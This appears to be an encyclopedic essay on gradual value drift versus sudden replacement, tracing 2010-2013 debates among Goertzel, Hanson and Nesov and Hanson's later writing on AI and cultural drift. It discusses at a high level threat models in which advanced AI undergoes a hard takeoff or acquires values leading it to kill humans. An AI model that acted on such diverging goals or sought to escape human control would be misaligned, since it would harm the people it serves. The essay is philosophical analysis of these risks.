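# Gradual value change, sudden replacement, and whether the future is optimised for our values

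## How the question arose and the terms it uses

Value drift is a gradual change in what people, or whatever comes after them, ultimately care about, without anyone having chosen the result. Sudden replacement happens when one set of values stops guiding the world within a short time because the people who hold it die or lose power. Most people would call sudden replacement a catastrophe and drift ordinary history. Yet enough drift could also produce a world guided by values that nobody alive today would share. The question is whether our different reactions to the two are any evidence about how good that world would be.

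Some writers think only the outcome matters, so losing our values slowly is as bad as losing them quickly. Others accept gradual change because every generation's values have drifted from those of its ancestors. A middle group thinks it depends on how the values change, and in particular on whether the people who held the earlier values would have approved after learning more and thinking longer. The dispute took its present form between 2010 and 2013, in online arguments about artificial intelligence.

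### The exchange of 2013

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) introduced the Singularity Institute as a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to reason across the whole range of tasks that people can. In 2013 the Institute's supporters and critics were arguing online about whether its research plan was feasible, and much of the argument seemed to depend on how quickly AI would improve. In a "hard takeoff", an AI repeatedly improves its own design, using each improved version to make the next, and becomes vastly more capable before anyone can intervene. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated the likelihood of something like this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as a book under both their names. Many people assumed that the case for the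 Institute's work depended entirely on a hard takeoff.

One participant in the 2013 discussion denied this, arguing that an AI that grew slowly into a global power could threaten humanity just as much, and that the danger did not require an AI at all. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would copy a particular person's brain into software in enough detail for the software to think as the person did. A civilisation of emulated people could lose humanity's original values without any conflict or hostile machine. For example, employers might copy the emulated people who worked hardest, and after enough rounds of copying the population would care about different things.

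Another participant agreed that it would be better to avoid such an outcome but doubted that it was so terrible, because gradual change feels as if we had simply changed our minds. For example, we no longer prize honour as the ancient Greeks did, but this does not feel like having been wiped out along with our values.

The answer was that the details of the process do not matter. The result is bad because someone or something would be steering the future towards ends other than our values. "Our values" refers here to a fixed idea, whose content does not depend on what people later want or on whether anyone is left who wants it.

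A participant who had once found this hard to accept suggested illustrating it with a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating the forms of being that we care about. In one of these futures, which could arise without anyone attacking anyone else, the most competitive way of life is constant drudgery, in which workers labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output.

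Bostrom's drudgery scenario is a better test than Greek honour because nobody's values have yet been shaped by the change it describes. Modern readers judge the Greek change by the values it produced, so it is hardly surprising that it looks harmless to them.

### The dispute of 2010

Much of this had come up three years earlier in Ben Goertzel's essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published on 29 October 2010. Goertzel ran the AI company Novamente and had once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. He argued against what he took to be the Institute's central belief, that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He could find no clear argument for this belief, so he put one together himself.

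Goertzel's reconstruction of the argument, in the full text carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), has four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second is that human value is fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon diverge into something with no respect for them. The third is that hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from a design not proven safe would probably produce a system that did not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He replied to the second that human value has changed throughout history, already takes several forms, will probably go on changing alongside AI, and is "fairly robust".

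In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson (2010) agreed with part of this. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, but he thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values unlike ours, who would behave in ways we dislike. He called this "ok (if not ideal)" because our own values differ from our ancestors', and he thought the risks of a world government set up to prevent it were worse.

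A rebuttal to both men appeared on 30 October. Its author compared them to people who make their peace with death. Someone who believes death is almost impossible to avoid, and who also finds it terrible, feels pressure to conclude that it is an illusion or a good thing. But whether we can avoid something and whether it is bad are separate matters. The author applied the same reasoning to values, arguing that if future agents have different values, they will not optimise the future for ours, and it will be nowhere near as good as it could have been. On this view, that is true whether the change is sudden or gradual, but sudden change is easier to recognise as morally relevant.

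The comparison with death works as a warning about motives, but it gives no independent reason to think that drift is bad, and a reader who did not already think so could treat it as name-calling. It also fits its two targets, Hanson and Goertzel, unequally. Hanson wrote as though they held the same view, but Goertzel claimed that human value survives a lot of change, which implies that little is lost. Hanson expected real divergence and behaviour that we would dislike, and was prepared to put up with it. He conceded that drift is less than ideal but objected to what stopping it would require, so he had already separated the two matters that the rebuttal accused him of confusing. The rebuttal in turn conceded that the loss might be impossible to avert. The remaining disagreement was largely about how much worse than ideal a drifted future would be.

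### Values, standards and optimisation

The word "ultimately" in the definition of value drift matters because people often change their opinions without changing what they ultimately care about. Suppose a medieval moralist condemns lending at interest, then sees what credit does for a modern economy and accepts it. If he cared about people's welfare all along, he has changed a belief about loans and kept his values. Honour is harder to classify. The Greeks may have prized it because a fearsome reputation kept a family safe, in which case we pursue the same end through courts and police. But they may also have come to prize it for its own sake, as people enjoy sex without wanting children, in which case something they ultimately cared about has faded. The phrase "we changed our minds" covers both kinds of change, so people may find it comforting partly because they are thinking of cases of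 learning, in which nobody lost anything.

In another post, *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson gives a reason for treating values differently from beliefs. Further experience and thought might repair damage to a person's memories or beliefs, but a person whose deep values have changed will not want to change them back. In standard decision theory, agents update their beliefs on evidence, but their values never change. This is why designers of artificial minds have long presumed that such minds would fight to keep their values fixed.

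Writers use "value drift" in different ways. The short web entry *value drift* applies the term to both people and AI systems, and covers changes in goals, often in directions nobody originally intended. The forum question *Is value drift net positive net negative or neither* reports definitions as broad as any change in values and as narrow as a person's waning motivation to do altruistic things. On the narrow definition, drift is bad almost automatically. Similarly, in the 2013 exchange, the defender of the outcome view remarked that if a change is not bad, there has not been much value drift. That makes "drift is bad" true by definition, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that changes in values are bad. If drift means any change in values, its critics have to show that it is bad.

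To do so they need a standard, meaning a set of values for scoring futures. A future is optimised for a standard when whoever controls it steers towards the outcomes that score highest by that standard. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose three possible futures score as follows:

| | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by today's values | 100 | 70 | 5 |
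| Score by the successors' values | 20 | 60 | 90 |

Successors with enough power and skill will bring about Future C. They don't need to wish us harm to do this, and by their own values they have done as well as anyone could. By today's values, they have chosen the worst of the three futures and lost 95 points. Less capable successors who aimed for C but only reached B would have lost 30. The loss depends on how much the two sets of scores differ and how effectively the successors pursue their own values.

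The example uses today's values as a fixed standard, which stays the same whatever people later come to want. A moving standard instead uses the values people hold in each period, and by that standard Future C looks excellent. The 2013 reply depends on a fixed standard.

That reply is about how well the future goes by our values, which is easy to mistake for a worry about whether anyone will still hold them. A future in which nobody shares our values might still go well by them, if its inhabitants happened to want things that we would have been glad to see. It might also go terribly despite being full of people who share our values, if they had no power to act on them. Many parents do care that later generations hold the same values, but that is one value among others, and the outcome view does not require it.

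"Our values" might mean the outlook of educated people in rich countries today, which differs a good deal from that of Confucius or a medieval Muslim jurist. It might instead mean a core that nearly all human societies have shared, such as the belief that you should not stab someone who has just saved your life. The past changes that Goertzel and Hanson cite are mostly changes in local outlooks. If the core has survived all of recorded history, then history is poor evidence about what losing it would be like. But those who defend a fixed standard need to explain what it contains. Goertzel thought human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and if he is right, it may not be definite enough to judge distant futures by.

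### Three questions in one

The 2013 exchange runs together three questions: how a change of values feels, whether it wrongs anyone, and how good the result is.

Read strictly, the remark about the Greeks is a claim about feeling, that gradual change seems less like a disaster. Most people do feel this way, but gradual change could still be a disaster. Feelings also depend on when a person lives relative to the change. People who live before it may dread it, and people living through it may hardly notice. Those who come after will usually be content, because they judge by the values they ended up with, and they would be about as content whether the change had been an improvement or a disaster.

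Whether a change wrongs anyone depends on what people do to one another along the way. The contrast between being wiped out and changing our minds draws much of its force from this, because the two cases differ in whether people die as well as in speed. A fair test of speed would compare a fast change and a slow one that end in the same values without killing anyone, and nobody in the exchange makes that comparison. The speed of a change also doesn't settle whether anyone has done wrong. A government that conditioned its citizens over several generations to want only what suited it would wrong them very slowly. If a natural plague killed every human being and left the planet to some other intelligent species, the replacement would be sudden but nobody would have done wrong. Goertzel showed a concern of this kind in 2010, when he hoped that people would be able to transcend the human condition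 but did not want to see anyone forced to. He objected to the force, and that objection would stand even if the people forced ended up better off.

How good the result is depends on the standard used to judge it and on what the future contains. A population could drift into the drudgery Bostrom describes through its own free choices, without anyone being wronged. A conqueror could commit terrible crimes and then govern in a way the victims would have admired.

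The questions about wrongs and results are partly connected, though, because most people's values concern how things come about as well as where they end up. Judging the future by those values means judging the whole course of events and counting every killing and deception against it. A violent replacement is then worse than a peaceful drift to the same final state. How much worse depends on how much weight a finite number of wrongs has relative to everything that follows, which could outweigh them many times over if the future is very long.

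## The view that the outcome decides and the speed does not

The rebuttal to Goertzel and Hanson in October 2010 took only a few sentences to argue that a change of values is equally bad whether it comes quickly or slowly. A pseudonymous forum user, red75 (2010), in *What does it mean to optimize future?*, replied eleven days later and named the rebuttal's author as Vladimir Nesov. His argument needs four premises:

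1. Whoever controls the future will steer it by their own values.
2. Their values will differ from ours.
3. If their values differ from ours, they will not steer the future towards the outcomes that score highest by our values.
4. If nobody steers the future towards those outcomes, it will be worse by our values than it could have been.

It follows that the future will be worse by our values than it could have been. None of the premises is about how long the values took to change, so if the argument works for a conquest, it also works for a thousand years of drift that leads to the same values shaping the future.

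### Which premises are facts and which are definitions

The first two premises are empirical, and either could be false. The first fails if nobody controls the future, or if the people in charge are too weak or too divided to steer it. The second fails if values hardly change, or if they change among the public but not among whoever is in charge. A defender of the argument pointed out that a "singleton", a single authority with final control over the world, could keep pursuing the original values while the people under it came to want many other things. The defender did not count this as value drift.

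The third premise contains a factual claim, even though it looks like a definition. Two sets of values can differ and still rank the same future highest. Two parents may disagree about whether honesty matters more than kindness and still raise a child in the same way, if honesty and kindness never conflict in practice. The premise therefore holds only if the difference in values changes which outcomes rank highest.

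The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, since no future can score higher than the best one by the same standard. But "could have been" implies that someone could have brought about a better future. If nobody could have stopped the original values from drifting, the resulting future may have been the best one available.

None of this shows how much worse the future will be. red75 first tried to measure the loss by taking the future that the successors like best and comparing their score for it with ours. In the example of three futures, the successors score Future C at 90 and we score it at 5, a difference of 85. A commenter, Matt Simpson, replied that the argument uses only our values to score two futures, one in which our descendants keep our values and one in which they don't. We score Future A at 100 and Future C at 5, so the loss is 95. Simpson added that, on Nesov's view, the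 first future scores astronomically higher than the second. That is a further empirical claim, and the four premises would still be true if the difference were tiny.

The argument also depends on the assumption that our values concern what happens after we die, as most people's plainly do. One participant in the 2010 discussion observed that nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life if it meant someone would torture their family a minute after they died.

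Bostrom's classification of disasters fits the outcome view. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It describes the size of a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them and how probable it is, but not by how quickly it would strike. Its categories include "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. Because both count as existential risks, a slow loss can be among the worst things that could happen, though this doesn't show that the two are equally bad.

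### Drift that is bad by definition

An earlier version of the 2013 definition, on which a change that isn't bad hardly counts as drift, appeared in 2010. Someone objected that value drift happens to real people, so no definition can make it bad. The reply compared drift to a bucket of 20 apples, each weighing at least 100 grams. That description implies that the apples weigh at least two kilograms in total, even though the bucket is a real object.

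The reply is correct, but if "drift" means a change that makes the future worse by our values, we still have to find out whether any particular change is drift. Goertzel could accept the definition and say that recorded history contains very little drift, since he thought human value had survived all its changes fairly well. Hanson could accept it too and say that history contains a good deal of drift, which we have learned to live with. The definition therefore wouldn't settle any of their disagreements with Nesov.

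The 2013 definition would also make drift much harder to detect. A historian can find out whether people stopped caring about honour by reading what they wrote and seeing what they fought over. To find out whether this was drift by that definition, the historian would have to work out how good the later world was by the earlier people's values. A change in one obscure preference might involve far more drift than a change in almost everything people cared about. The answer would also depend on whose values were used, so an ancient Greek might call the decline of honour drift even though most of us would not.

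The four premises work better if "drift" has its ordinary meaning, in which drift can be good or bad. The second premise is then a claim that historians and forecasters can investigate.

### How much slowness saves

Even if a slow change and a fast one end in the same place, the slow one leaves some good years along the way. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a way to measure their value. He plots how good things are for humanity at each moment and treats the value of the whole future as the area under the curve. The value of changing humanity's course is the area between the old curve and the new one.

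Suppose the world is worth 100 points per period by our values, and a change of values will reduce this to 20. In a sudden replacement, the fall happens at once. In a gradual drift, it happens in equal steps over ten periods, so the world is worth 100 in the first period, 92 in the second and so on down to 28 in the tenth, and then 20 for good. The first ten periods of the drift total 640 points. If the future lasts 1,000 periods, the other 990 add 19,800. The table gives the totals and includes a third kind of decline, in which nothing changes for ten periods and then the whole fall happens at once.

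| | 1,000 periods, all counting equally | Endless future, each period counting 0.9 times the one before |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Sudden fall at the start | 20,000 | 200 |
| Gradual fall over ten periods | 20,440 | 531 |
| Sudden fall after ten periods | 20,800 | 721 |

When all periods count equally, the sudden fall at the start loses 80,000 points. The gradual fall loses 440 fewer, or about 0.6% less. That percentage would be even smaller in a longer future, because a ten-period decline would take up a smaller share of the time. The decline would have to last all 1,000 periods to halve the loss.

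The last row of the table shows that gradual drift beats an immediate collapse only because some of the loss comes later. A civilisation that kept its values for ten periods and then lost them all at once would do better than one whose values started drifting straight away.

In the right-hand column, each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the first ten periods carry about 65% of all the weight in an endless future. The loss is now 800 points for the sudden fall and 469 for the gradual one, which is about 41% less. This difference depends heavily on how steeply we discount, and shrinks to about 5% if each period counts 0.99 times as much as the one before.

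So speed can matter a great deal to people who discount the future steeply, and defenders of the outcome view have to say why we shouldn't. Russell, in *Problems for Impartiality*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked why harms and benefits should count for less simply because they come later. Parfit imagined someone who has just turned 21 and learns that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Discounting can justify this, because at a steep enough rate a death 2,000 years away counts for less than a dessert now. If a period is a year, the 0.9 weighting makes a benefit a century from now count for less than a thirty-thousandth of the same benefit today.

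Parfit's argument against discounting for time alone is convincing, but a better reason to give later periods less weight is that we may never reach them. If civilisation had a 10% chance of ending in each period for some unrelated reason, its expected value would follow the right-hand column exactly. People who expect humanity to die out fairly soon anyway should therefore care quite a lot about whether its values change quickly or slowly. The outcome view is strongest when the future is likely to be long.

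### The future as a history

Adding up periods in this way assumes that we can score each one separately. People don't always judge lives or societies like that. We may think less of a prosperous country once we learn that its founders massacred the previous inhabitants, even if every citizen is now happy.

red75 raised a related problem in reply to Simpson. The future is a sequence of states of the world, and a standard that scores single states doesn't say which sequence is best. The original post had illustrated this with an imaginary machine that wants to make paperclips, up to a maximum of 50. If the machine looks for the shortest route to the highest score, it makes 50 paperclips as fast as it can and then shuts itself down. If it looks for the longest route, it behaves erratically on its way to the same score. Both versions of the machine score states in the same way and yet produce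 different histories. (red75 later said that the model needed a fuller description of the machine for the example to work.)

At first red75 assumed that scoring single states would be enough, because an agent can't use a past event that has left no trace in the present. red75 later withdrew this assumption because it gave the agent no way to single out a state in which it had lost its memory. The same problem arises with killing. If a conqueror murdered a whole people and destroyed every record of them, a description of the world a thousand years later might contain no sign that they had existed, and a standard that scored only the later world would not count the murders.

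The outcome view should therefore count the whole history as the outcome. Bostrom does something like this when he considers a civilisation that flourishes until it uses up the resources within its reach. It ends with nothing, but he doesn't call this a whimper, because humanity might have achieved a good part of its potential by then.

This is a real concession, since one change of values can now be better than another that ends in the same place. But it does not undermine the four premises. Successors with different values will aim for the histories they like best, which will probably not be the ones we like best. A better path also does not improve the world it leads to.

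We can include how the change happens in the earlier sums. Suppose the sudden replacement involves mass killing, which, by our values, is a loss of 5,000 points. The sudden replacement is then worth 15,000 points over 1,000 periods, and the peaceful drift is still worth 20,440. The drift is clearly better, but it is still 79,560 points short of a future in which nothing was lost. The peacefulness of the change would have to be worth nearly 800 periods of the world at its best to make up the difference. Someone could value it that highly, but they would then be closer to the view that everything depends on how values change.

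Some people would refuse to assign a number to how bad killing is and would say that nobody may kill, whatever the benefits. This gives them a decisive reason never to bring about a violent replacement, but they would still need another way to judge how good the world would be after a peaceful drift.

Replacement by killing can also be slow. Another of Bostrom's whimpers is conquest by a hostile alien civilisation, which would take a long time because our descendants might by then occupy many galaxies. Few people would find such a conquest more acceptable than a quick one.

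In the end, red75 accepted that Nesov might value a future that maximises a fixed standard, and suggested only that Nesov might be mistaken about his own values.

### Deathism and impossible wishes

Nesov called accepting value drift "value deathism", by analogy with people who accept death because it looks unavoidable. He considered value drift a loss even if we can't prevent it.

One commenter replied that what is possible should affect what we want. Suppose someone's deepest wish is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge. Mathematicians have proved that this is impossible. The commenter thought that a person who learns of the proof should stop trying and also stop wanting to succeed.

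The advice to stop trying is sound, but the advice to stop wanting is less convincing, and the example of squaring the circle makes it look better than it is. Squaring the circle is logically impossible, so there is no possible future in which the person succeeds to compare with the actual one. A future that keeps our values is at least conceivable, and we can compare it with the one we expect. A mother whose child has an incurable illness should stop paying for useless treatments, but it would be odd to tell her to stop wishing the child were well.

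The commenter has a point about the fourth premise, which compares the actual future with what it "could have been". If drift is unavoidable, no available future was better, and the premise is false as it stands. Nesov could instead compare the actual future with the best one we can imagine, and it would still be worse, but that comparison wouldn't give anyone a reason to act, because the imagined future isn't available.

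A second commenter made the point by joking that they were defeatist for not even trying to become the undisputed ruler of the universe, which would be wonderful but is unlikely, and trying would be counterproductive. People often give up on unlikely goals without deceiving themselves about whether those goals are worth having. Hanson took much the same position in 2010.

The charge of deathism is right that whether we can avoid a loss may depend on when we ask. Bostrom warns that once evolution has begun to erode our values, it could be difficult or impossible to stop, and that the only workable way to avoid the result may be to prevent the process from starting. If people decide early on that drift is unavoidable and talk themselves into not minding, they lose the motive to act during the only period when acting would help, and their prediction comes true partly because they made it.

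A different critic worried more about people who did mind drift. If they think a drifted future is nearly worthless, they may take enormous risks to prevent it. Suppose we score a future that keeps our values at 100, a drifted future at 20 and extinction at 0. Any gamble with more than a 20% chance of keeping our values then looks better than accepting drift, even if losing means extinction. Several groups with different values could each reason this way, and together they might well destroy everything.

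This is a good reason to be careful about acting on the outcome view, especially for people who are unsure of their own scores, but it doesn't show that drift is harmless. The danger of extinction is also part of the outcome, so on this view rival groups should prefer a compromise to a fight whenever the compromise scores better by their own values. For example, a compromise that each group scored at 60 would beat an even chance of victory or extinction, which is worth only 50.

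### Competition that ends in joyless work

Bostrom's drudgery scenario, in which competition leaves nothing but repetitive work, could come about slowly and without any killing. If the result still seems terrible, then a slow and peaceful transition is not enough to make it acceptable.

Copying the hardest-working emulated people could lead there. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of emulated workers want only to work and the rest also want some leisure. Employers get slightly more out of the first group, so its numbers grow 5% faster with each round of copying. After about 95 rounds this group makes up half the population, and after about 190 rounds it makes up 99%. No worker has changed their mind, but those who liked leisure left fewer copies, so their values have almost disappeared. Although the change is gradual, it would be wrong to say that "we just changed our minds".

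The scenario also reveals a gap in Nesov's argument. His first premise is that whoever controls the future will steer it by their own values, but here nobody controls it. The employers may hate what is happening and carry on because any firm that copied happier workers would go out of business. The conclusion still follows, because the fourth premise requires only that nobody is steering towards what we value. The outcome view therefore covers more than Nesov's version of it, since it applies to changes in what powerful people want, changes in who holds power, and competition that leaves nobody with significant power.

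The scenario's support for the view depends on what the workers' lives are like. If they are miserable, almost everyone will agree that the future is bad, including the workers, so the case can't help us decide whether to judge it by our values or theirs. If they feel nothing, the world is about as empty as it would be after a sudden extinction. Someone who holds the outcome view can judge the slow and sudden routes to an empty world alike, while someone who accepts gradual change has to explain why the slow one is better.

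The hardest version is the one in which the workers love their work. They want to improve the eighth decimal place of an economic statistic, they spend every waking hour doing it, and they would hate to take a holiday. The future has gone very well by their values, but it has lost friendship, play, art and nearly everything else we hoped people would go on having.

Someone who holds the outcome view can consistently rely on our dismay at the contented workers while setting aside our feelings about speed, even though both are feelings, because they are reactions to different things. Our relief at a gradual change is a reaction to how an outcome came about, and it can be just as strong when the outcome is awful. Our dismay is a reaction to what the workers' world contains, and such reactions are part of our evidence about what we value. They can still mislead us, because we find it hard to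 imagine loving such work and may be picturing our own boredom instead of the workers' enjoyment. If the dismay went away once we had imagined their lives properly, we would have learned that less in this future conflicts with our values than we thought.

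## The view that drift is acceptable

Goertzel and Hanson both accepted that human values would keep changing. Goertzel did so because he expected little to be lost, while Hanson accepted the change despite the loss.

### Why the past looks reassuring

Goertzel's belief that human value is "fairly robust" fits his account of how people hold values. He wrote that people grasp their values mainly through habit, empathy and memories of particular events, and much less through anything they could write down. He did not say why this would make values robust, but cooking suggests one possible reason. Someone who learned to cook beside a parent can change every dish and still feed a family well, whereas a copying error in a written recipe can ruin a cake.

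He also thought that most of our present ideas would seem "extremely limited and ridiculous" once people had linked their brains to an advanced AGI. His examples were physical law, aliens and Friendly AI, which are mostly matters of belief, so he may not have been predicting a large change in values. He wanted the old-fashioned human race to continue for as long as some people preferred it, so his ideal future would add new ways of life without removing the old ones. The old ones might still disappear. In the example of the emulated workers, those who liked leisure disappeared even though no one forbade it.

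Values also change within a single life. A commenter on Nesov's post *value deathism* wrote that evolution "already killed you once, at puberty", and asked whether valuing sex had left readers so much worse off that they would give it up. Few adults would, though a nine-year-old who finds kissing disgusting might have chosen to stay that way. Puberty is an easy case because it mostly adds values, and teenagers still want friends, food and fun. The contented workers in Bostrom's scenario have gained a love of work but lost nearly all their other values.

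The same difference came up in a conversation between Hanson and a woman named Katja, which Lantz records in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She said she would not mind coming to like different foods, but would mind no longer caring whether she liked her food. When Hanson asked for an example of a change that worried her, she suggested AIs that "just want to make profit". He answered that people already want to make a profit. That is true, but they also want other things, and her worry was about losing those.

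Lantz also records Hanson's account of how farming pressured people to adopt values such as obedience and respect for hierarchy. As people have grown richer over the past few centuries, that pressure has eased, and they have partly returned to the values of foragers. They behave like farmers at work and like foragers at home, where they prefer democracy, travel and art. If this is right, some forager values survived thousands of years of farming, which is good evidence for Goertzel's claim that human value is robust.

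Hanson himself is less confident that anything keeps values from drifting far. In 2018 he compared their drift to a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, and said he saw no obvious limit to how far they might go. He pointed out that human culture already allows a very wide range of values and that genetic engineering would widen it.

If he is right, we can take little comfort from history, because the typical distance of a random walk from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each generation takes one step, the roughly 200 generations of recorded history have moved values about 14 steps. After a million generations the distance would be about 1,000 steps, or about 70 times as far. Even if every change so far had been harmless, we would have tried only values close to the ones we started with.

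We also shouldn't expect drifting values to return to where they started. A random walk along a single line, say between stricter and looser sexual morals, is certain to return to its starting point eventually. But values can differ in far more than three ways, and even on a three-dimensional grid the chance of ever returning is only about one in three. It falls further as dimensions are added.

Real values probably don't follow a random walk, because human biology keeps pulling them back, as the return of forager habits suggests. But people who could redesign their own brains might weaken or remove that pull.

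### The cost of preventing drift

Hanson said in 2010 that drift is "ok (if not ideal)" and that a world government set up soon to prevent it would be riskier. The second claim is about risk, so someone who thinks drift is a serious loss can still accept it.

The two claims are still connected, because how much risk is worth taking depends on how bad drift would be. In the earlier example, a future that keeps our values scores 100 and a drifted one scores 20. If a world government would either keep our values or end in a permanent tyranny that scores 0, it is worth having even at a 75% chance of tyranny. If a drifted future would score 90 instead, the government is worth having only if that chance is below 10%. Someone who thinks drift is a mild loss can therefore easily accept Hanson's claim about cost. To accept it, someone who thinks drift would destroy nearly everything of value has to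 believe that a world government would almost certainly go wrong, or that it would fail to stop the drift anyway.

Trying to prevent drift might fail, or might succeed with terrible consequences. Hanson has argued that a civilisation determined to prevent drift might have to stay at home, since colonies around other stars would be too far away to control. It might then leave most of the universe empty for a billion years. On the outcome view, that is an enormous loss and counts against the policy.

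World government may not be the only option, though. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines futures in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as one past example. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many parties or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, prevent such a future. If defence were much easier than attack, for instance, a society that didn't work its people to exhaustion could survive beside neighbours that did.

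Hanson's claim about cost covers only the first of these. Strong coordination would presumably need strict enforcement, so it might carry some of the same risks. A defensive advantage would not require anyone to rule the world, but it would depend on which weapons turn out to be possible. Even with that advantage, a society safe from its neighbours could still drift on its own.

Goertzel was concerned about a different harm. He thought advanced AGI would help cure diseases, so holding it back over speculative dangers would mean letting people die. He summarised this objection as "You're killing my grandma." He didn't rule out control altogether, and listed an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies as one later option. But he objected to delaying AGI for years in the name of safety before anyone had studied early AGI systems. That is a reason to build AGI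 soon, but it has little bearing on whether drift is bad.

### The charge that the worry proves too much

Hanson later used the argument from past generations against people who fear AI. He argued in 2018 that most changes in human values happen because new people replace old ones, so he could not see why new humans with new values were less of a problem than new AIs with new values.

By 2023 Hanson was accusing these people of "othering" AIs, or treating them as alien and threatening because they were different. Panickssery (2023), in *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*, quotes Hanson's *Quillette* article, which attributed this partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change. Hanson described AIs as our descendants, or "mind children". The article also considered the fear that endless change might take civilisation somewhere we don't want to go. Hanson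 wrote that people have gained from change so far but may have been lucky, and that it might be worth considering creating central powers able to control change worldwide. He had been more opposed to world government in 2010.

His review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, made the comparison with human descendants into a formal objection. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises the book as making two arguments:

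- Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Similarly, nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us.
- States of mind that contain joy, or anything else of value, are rare among possible minds. An AI produced by training would therefore probably have none.

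Hanson replied that these arguments "prove way too much", because they apply to any descendants whom training or natural selection has changed. We could divide all future creatures into a small group, "us", and a much bigger one, "them". We can't predict what the bigger group will want, so the first argument implies that it will kill the smaller one and that we must prevent the bigger group from existing. But the smaller group will have changed too, so the second argument implies that nobody in either group will be happy and that it hardly matters which survives.

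An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Hanson is right about killing, since many powerful peoples have lived for centuries beside weaker ones with different values without exterminating them, though others did. He is also right that changed minds can be happy, since our minds have changed from those of our forager ancestors and many of us are happy.

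It is much less clear that very distant descendants with very different values would create a future that is good by our standard. Nesov denied this in 2010, writing about people as well as machines. Hanson's objection therefore works best against someone who fears strange values in AIs but not equally strange values in humans. A consistent defender of the outcome view will agree that the argument applies to humans too, and will worry about both.

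Hanson also gave three reasons to doubt the book's arguments. He thought that joy is probably common among minds, that a mind's training lets us predict at least some of what it will want, and that people may have a long time to respond to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like. Commenters disagreed about the second reason. Falk Lieder argued that a liking for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things and new products can set those detectors off. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. If Grunewald is right, we cannot predict in much detail what our descendants will care about, even if nobody builds an AI.

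The doubt about joy only partly supports accepting drift. The workers who love their drudgery may be full of joy, but their world would still lack friendship and art.

### Hanson's alarm about cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has warned that changing values threaten civilisation, although he had called drift "ok". His George Mason University page, *Robin D. Hanson*, names "cultural drift" as the underlying cause of falling birth rates worldwide. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Ivan summarises Hanson's view as "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

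Cultural evolution works roughly like natural selection. Different societies have different customs, and those whose customs help them survive and grow tend to spread, while the rest die out or copy their neighbours. Nobody needs to understand why a custom works. But the process works only if there are many separate societies and bad customs do visible damage. Hanson thinks both conditions have weakened. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), another interview, lists among his main ideas the claim that a single world culture is a historical anomaly.

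He accepts that selection still deals with local and short-term effects. A company whose staff never turn up will soon fail, and other companies will avoid its example. But a world culture that leads people to have too few children may not suffer the consequences for a century, and there may be no separate culture left to show an alternative that works.

"Drift" here means change that selection fails to correct, as in biology, where genetic drift is change through chance. This is different from value drift. If competition turned everyone into contented drudges, that would be an extreme case of value drift but not cultural drift in Hanson's sense, because the drudges would be very well adapted to their world. A free and prosperous society with one child per couple might match our values for several generations, but it would alarm Hanson from the start.

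So his alarm is about failing to adapt and survive, which is consistent with most of what he said in 2010. He was then discussing creatures shaped by competition, who would presumably be good at surviving. In the conversation that Lantz records, his most confident prediction is that our descendants "will be adaptive to their circumstances". This could come true even if our present civilisation dwindles, because groups with more children would replace it.

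The Amish, a Christian community with large families and little modern technology, are the usual example. To use invented numbers, if such a group starts as one ten-thousandth of the population and doubles every 25 years while everyone else halves every 50, it will outnumber everyone else after about 220 years. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* expresses puzzlement at the alarm and doubt that this will happen, partly because the Amish may change too, with liberal groups splitting off until liberals are the majority again.

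Another reader objected that, even on Hanson's own account, the problem corrects itself and so is no reason to worry. If all that matters is that somebody well adapted survives, a world of Amish farmers is a success. To see that world as a disaster, one has to care about something the farmers might not carry on, such as scientific research or fast innovation. Hanson's alarm is about adaptation, but it seems to rest partly on caring about what our civilisation has and its successors might lack, which is close to Nesov's worry.

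Hanson's alarm also makes it harder for him to rely on the past. In 2010 he took comfort in how our values differ from our ancestors'. He now thinks that much recent change has escaped the selection that used to correct mistakes, so the part of the record we know best is weak evidence for letting values change. But his alarm gives him no reason to support a world government that would hold values still, because on his theory that would leave one culture with no rivals and nothing to correct its mistakes.

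### What the Greeks would have thought

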